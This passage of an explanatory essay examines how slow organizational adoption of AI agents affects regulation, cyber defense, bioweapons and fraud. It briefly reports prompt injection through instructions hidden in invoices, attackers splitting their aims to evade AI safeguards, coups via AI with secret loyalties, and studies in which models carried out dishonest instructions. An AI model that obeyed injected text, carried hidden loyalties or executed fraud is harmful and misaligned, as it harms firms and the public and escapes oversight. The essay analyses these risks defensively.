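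| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Developers of those models |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Start on December 2, 2027 | Suppliers and the firms that use the systems |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Start on August 2, 2028 | Suppliers and the firms that use the systems |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Amodei's proposal | Leading AI companies |
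| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic |

The duties that the European Commission's *AI Act* sets for high-risk uses come closest to regulating how a firm builds an agent into its work, because they cover matters such as record-keeping and human supervision. The Act lists uses in critical infrastructure, education and employment as high-risk, among others, but not paying invoices. The duties would therefore apply to an agent that sorts job applications at the pump manufacturer, but probably not to the one that pays its suppliers.

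The duty to support staff's understanding of AI does cover the invoice agent. Since July 2026, however, a firm only has to take measures to support this understanding and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. This is easier for small firms, but a training video might satisfy the duty even though it won't teach anyone to spot a split invoice.

Amodei's proposals are for AI companies. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability might affect other firms indirectly, since an AI company that could have to pay for an agent's mistakes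 has a reason to insist that customers check the agent's work.

The waiting period is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now, though Amodei said it might lengthen the wait. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards.

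The wait applies only to AI companies, but it could also give other firms more time by delaying better agents. In the example with fast firms, oversight was seven months late. If agents needed two more generations of models before they could do half of office tasks, and every leading company waited 90 days each time, the waits would add at most six months, leaving oversight about one month late. Waits of 14 days would add less than one month in total. The real effect would probably be smaller in both cases, because the companies could keep using their older models while they waited.

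## Whether adoption friction limits misuse

The friction that slows firms also limits misuse, but only when the people who want to do harm depend on an organization that is slow to change. It doesn't stop a criminal who needs only a laptop. Friction seems to have slowed biological weapons programs, but in cybersecurity it mostly slows the defenders. Inside a firm or a government, needing many people's cooperation also protects against misuse, and agents could remove that need.

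### Why defenders are slower

A small criminal group can skip nearly everything a firm has to settle before deploying an agent. It has no old software to connect, no lawyers to consult and no customers to compensate if something breaks, and it steals the access it needs.

Defenders have to change a routine. Suppose the maker of the pump manufacturer's accounting software discovers a flaw and releases a fix. Someone at the firm has to find every computer that runs the program, including any that a plant bought without telling head office. They then have to test the fix, agree on a shutdown time with the treasurer and the production manager, install the fix and check that everything still works. The production manager and the computer staff probably have a truce here too, in which the manager accepts one shutdown a month and the staff have stopped asking for more. Drawing on almost 25 years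 of finding and fixing such flaws, Farquhar (2026) writes in *Why Johnny Can't Patch* that large companies are slow because the person who should install a fix is sometimes not allowed to and sometimes doesn't want to.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical while defenders' problems are always political. As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success when it breaks in, which a defending agent often lacks. The attacker also loses little if an attack fails, whereas a bad fix can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack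 would. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

An attacker can get more use from an unreliable agent than a defender gets from a far more reliable one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacking agent fails 98% of the time. If it tries 1,000 firms, it gets into about 20. Now suppose a defending agent succeeds 98% of the time and installs 40 fixes a month without asking anyone. If each fix has a 2% chance of stopping something important, the chance of at least one stoppage in a month is 55%, and the firm would probably soon switch the agent off.

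The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). But software makers do much of that work, and their customers still have to install the fixes. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, and another 1,093 in November (Selden, 2026, *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*). Faster discovery and repair have lengthened the queue of fixes waiting to be installed, as happens in other kinds of work when an early step speeds up.

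### How long fixes take

Figures from three companies show how far patching lags behind attacks. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's measurements of how soon attackers use a new flaw. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, and *Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarizes the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

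| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from the announcement of a serious flaw to its use in attacks | 3 days | Rapid7, July to September 2026 |
| Median time to fix a flaw that attackers are using | 87 days | Moody's, data from February 2026 |
| Median time to fix other flaws | 107 days | Moody's, data from February 2026 |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier | Verizon, 2026 report |
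| Share of flaws on a US government list of those in use by attackers that organizations had fully fixed | 26%, down from 38% | Verizon, 2026 report |

The Moody's and Verizon medians differ by a factor of two, presumably because the companies counted different flaws and organizations. Both datasets predate the attacks of autumn 2026, so firms may have become faster or slower since.

The three-day average applies only to flaws that attackers use, which are a tiny minority. Rapid7 counted 43 new ones in three months, while Google counted 10,477 newly announced flaws in July alone. Attackers also keep using old flaws. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) analyzed 1,656 flaws on the US government's list and found a median of 272 days between announcement and confirmed use in an attack. The delay was a week or less for 23% of the flaws and more than a year for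 47%. These figures probably overstate the delays, because the government may confirm an attack long after it happens. Still, a firm that fixes the newest flaws in three days but neglects older ones would remain easy to attack.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that a typical firm installs a fix after 87 days and attackers start after three, leaving the firm exposed for 84 days. If AI let attackers start after one day, the exposure would grow by only two days, whereas halving the time it takes to install a fix would shorten it by more than 40. The firm's routine affects exposure much more here than the attackers' speed does.

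The low cost of AI attacks is probably more dangerous than their speed. A gang that attacks five firms a week by hand would reach 60 in those 84 days. With agents, it might attack 500 a week and reach 6,000, including many that were previously too small to be worth attacking. These figures are also illustrative. Moody's also expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper.

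Large firms seem to have more trouble patching software. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) reports a survey of 1,300 security leaders by the software security company Chainguard. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 66% of leaders said their organization at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unfixed, compared with 27% at companies below $250 million. Leaders at the larger companies blamed disruption to operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%). One would expect these answers if coordination were the problem. But Chainguard profits from worry about flaws, and some small firms may report leaving fewer known flaws unfixed because they don't look for them.

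By December the NCSC was asking organizations to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). To meet that target, a firm that takes 87 days would have to decide in advance which systems its staff may shut down without permission, because asking the same people to hurry wouldn't be enough. That would mean renegotiating the truce with the production manager.

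### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, software makers were releasing record numbers of fixes, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they had used no new weaknesses. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

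This is reassuring about technology but not about organizations, because if the remedies were already well known, many of the victims probably lacked a routine for applying them. Horne spoke of weaknesses "tolerated for far too long." Nelson and Winter's search rule helps explain this tolerance, since managers have no reason to look for something better when a weakness has never caused a loss. But an agent can find in minutes an exposed digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

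Japan has some of the clearest numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives September's total as 303, so October's daily rate was about five times September's.

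The number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reported leaks, because when attackers break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may have to report a leak. People think AI was involved in many of the cases, but the commission's figures don't show how many. The count leaves out financial and telecoms companies, so the total was probably higher. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* (2026) cites experts who blame slow decisions inside Japanese organizations for letting the damage spread.

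On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies, though neither agency gave a total.

Rapid7 is more skeptical. Only 8% of the threat reports it tracked from July to September involved AI in a working role, and people still chose the targets. One of its executives said an explosion in attacks "hasn't materialized." But Rapid7's data end just as attacks began to rise in Britain and Japan, and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. The later reports are good evidence that attacks increased, though they don't measure how much of the increase AI caused.

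The FBI's advice also shows where friction helps a firm and where it doesn't. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that firms automatically disable stolen passwords and isolate affected computers, then have staff review the action. (A presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") This seems to contradict Chismon's view that a person should weigh each action, but Chismon's framework for judging automation includes whether an action can be reversed, and a firm can restore a password much more easily than it can recover stolen data.

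For payments, however, an attacker can hide instructions to an AI agent in an email or a supplier's invoice. The FBI therefore recommends that firms make it impossible for any system that reads such documents to start a payment without a person's approval. The pump manufacturer's invoice agent is such a system. Slow adoption protects a firm from losing money this way for as long as it hasn't embedded one.

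### Harmful groups are organizations too

If routines are hard to change in a factory, they should also be hard to change in an army or a terrorist group. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls a general version of this argument "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that how quickly a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to recruit, train and justify itself differently. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not take it up, while many newer ones did.

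By this theory, AI tools for cyberattacks should spread very fast, because they are cheap and an existing gang barely has to reorganize to use them. The gang already knows how to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money, so the agent only speeds up the break-in. That makes the agent a point solution for the attacker, while defenders need a system solution. News On Japan reports that a Japanese security company tested one publicly released attack agent by giving it three lines of instructions, and the simulated attack was finished in about three minutes.

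Moody's notes that expensive computing and AI companies' limits on access to their best models still hold some attackers back, but it expects these barriers to be temporary. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that models anyone can download are now four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten. A firm might take almost that long to install two rounds of fixes.

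In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on archives and interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet bioweapons programs. She found that programs with money, equipment and published science still tended to disappoint their sponsors. Much of the necessary know-how was tacit and belonged to teams, so it developed only where specialists worked together for a long time and could discuss their failures. Secrecy made this harder because managers who feared discovery divided up the work and limited who could talk to whom.

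These groups had much the same trouble as the GM manager who had photographs of the NUMMI plant but couldn't reproduce how it worked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work, but its biological attacks failed. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 still killed more than a dozen people, so organizational trouble doesn't make a group harmless.

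AI might weaken this barrier by supplying practical knowledge that a group would otherwise learn from experienced people. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures this knowledge with questions about laboratory problems that textbooks rarely cover. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

Someone who knows how a task is done may still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Because so few people finished, the trial could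 easily have missed a moderate benefit, and AI has improved greatly since then. The trial is decent evidence that tacit knowledge still mattered in 2025, but only weak evidence about the end of 2026.

Neither study tested a group, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed much of the difficulty to working in groups. AI can't make members of a secret group trust each other or report a failure to a leader who punishes it. But even without teaching anyone a manual skill, it could reduce the number of specialists a group needs, which would leave fewer people to coordinate and fewer who might lose their nerve and call the police.

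### Staff who can refuse

The people in charge of an organization can misuse it, just as outsiders can. Suppose the pump manufacturer's treasurer wants to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. The clerk has to accept the invoice, the warehouse record a delivery, and the production manager sign. The firm didn't hire any of them to watch the treasurer, but each can refuse, stall or tell an auditor.

This check works fairly often. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* found that tips uncovered 43% of the frauds it studied and more than half of those tips came from employees. Replacing the clerk and the warehouse staff with agents would remove some of the people who might notice a fraud.

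If each person whose help a scheme needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, a scheme that needs 20 people has a 12% chance of getting past all of them (0.9 to the power of 20). If agents do most of the work and the scheme needs only three people, the chance rises to 73%. Using 20 copies of one agent doesn't restore the protection, because they will probably all make the same choice. Assuming independence is too optimistic for people as well, since employees who see colleagues go along with something often do the same. At the American bank Wells Fargo, thousands of employees took part in opening accounts without customers' permission, and the bank had fired about 5,300 people over it by 2016.

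Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply the argument to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups can fail when enough of them refuse. A leader who could replace these people with AI would need far fewer supporters. The paper describes three ways this might happen: AI systems might obey a leader even against the law, someone might build secret loyalties into them, or a small group might have much stronger AI than anyone else.

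Slow adoption helps protect against a coup in which AI replaces soldiers, because an army that depends on soldiers needs their consent. It gives less protection against AI with hidden loyalties, which could enter many institutions through one supplier's model, or against a coup by one of the few companies that build the strongest AI, since they are also the fastest to use it. No one has yet carried out a coup like these, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on what AI may become able to do.

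One reply is that agents can refuse too. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. But this result doesn't hold for all models. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit rules against cheating reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are now old, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that an agent will object.

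Agents that refuse most harmful requests may still not prevent misuse if the person in charge can keep trying. A treasurer who asks a clerk to approve a false invoice takes a risk, because the clerk will remember. If an agent refuses, the treasurer can ask again in a new session with a more convincing story. The treasurer can also divide the scheme so that no agent sees enough to object, much as Rapid7 found some attackers splitting up their aims to get past AI companies' safeguards. Human routines have this weakness too, since people can do their part without knowing the whole scheme.

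Another reply is that agents leave better records than people, since an agent can log every instruction it receives, while the treasurer's quiet word with a clerk goes unrecorded. This could make fraud harder than it is now if the treasurer can't edit the log and someone outside the department reads it. The firm could also require two people to approve any change to the agent's instructions. Davidson and colleagues propose similar measures on a larger scale, including models that refuse to help with coups, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one group access to the strongest systems.

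### Where friction helps and where it hurts

The effect of adoption friction on misuse depends on how many people attackers and defenders each need. A scammer who uses AI to imitate a supplier's voice doesn't need an organization, so friction doesn't prevent the call.

| Kind of misuse | Whom friction slows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on known weaknesses | Mostly the defenders | Harms defense |
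| Scams by one person or a small gang | Hardly any attackers | Little or no protection |
| Biological weapons | The attackers | Protects, but AI may be weakening it |
| Fraud ordered by a manager | The manager, while staff do the work | Protects until agents replace the staff |
| Seizing power with AI | Plotters who need an army or a civil service | Protects in part, but hardly at all inside an AI company |

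A firm can change its routines at different speeds, removing delays that mostly help attackers while keeping those that mostly hinder them. The pump manufacturer, for example, could let software isolate a computer at three in the morning and still require two people to approve a new supplier's bank account.
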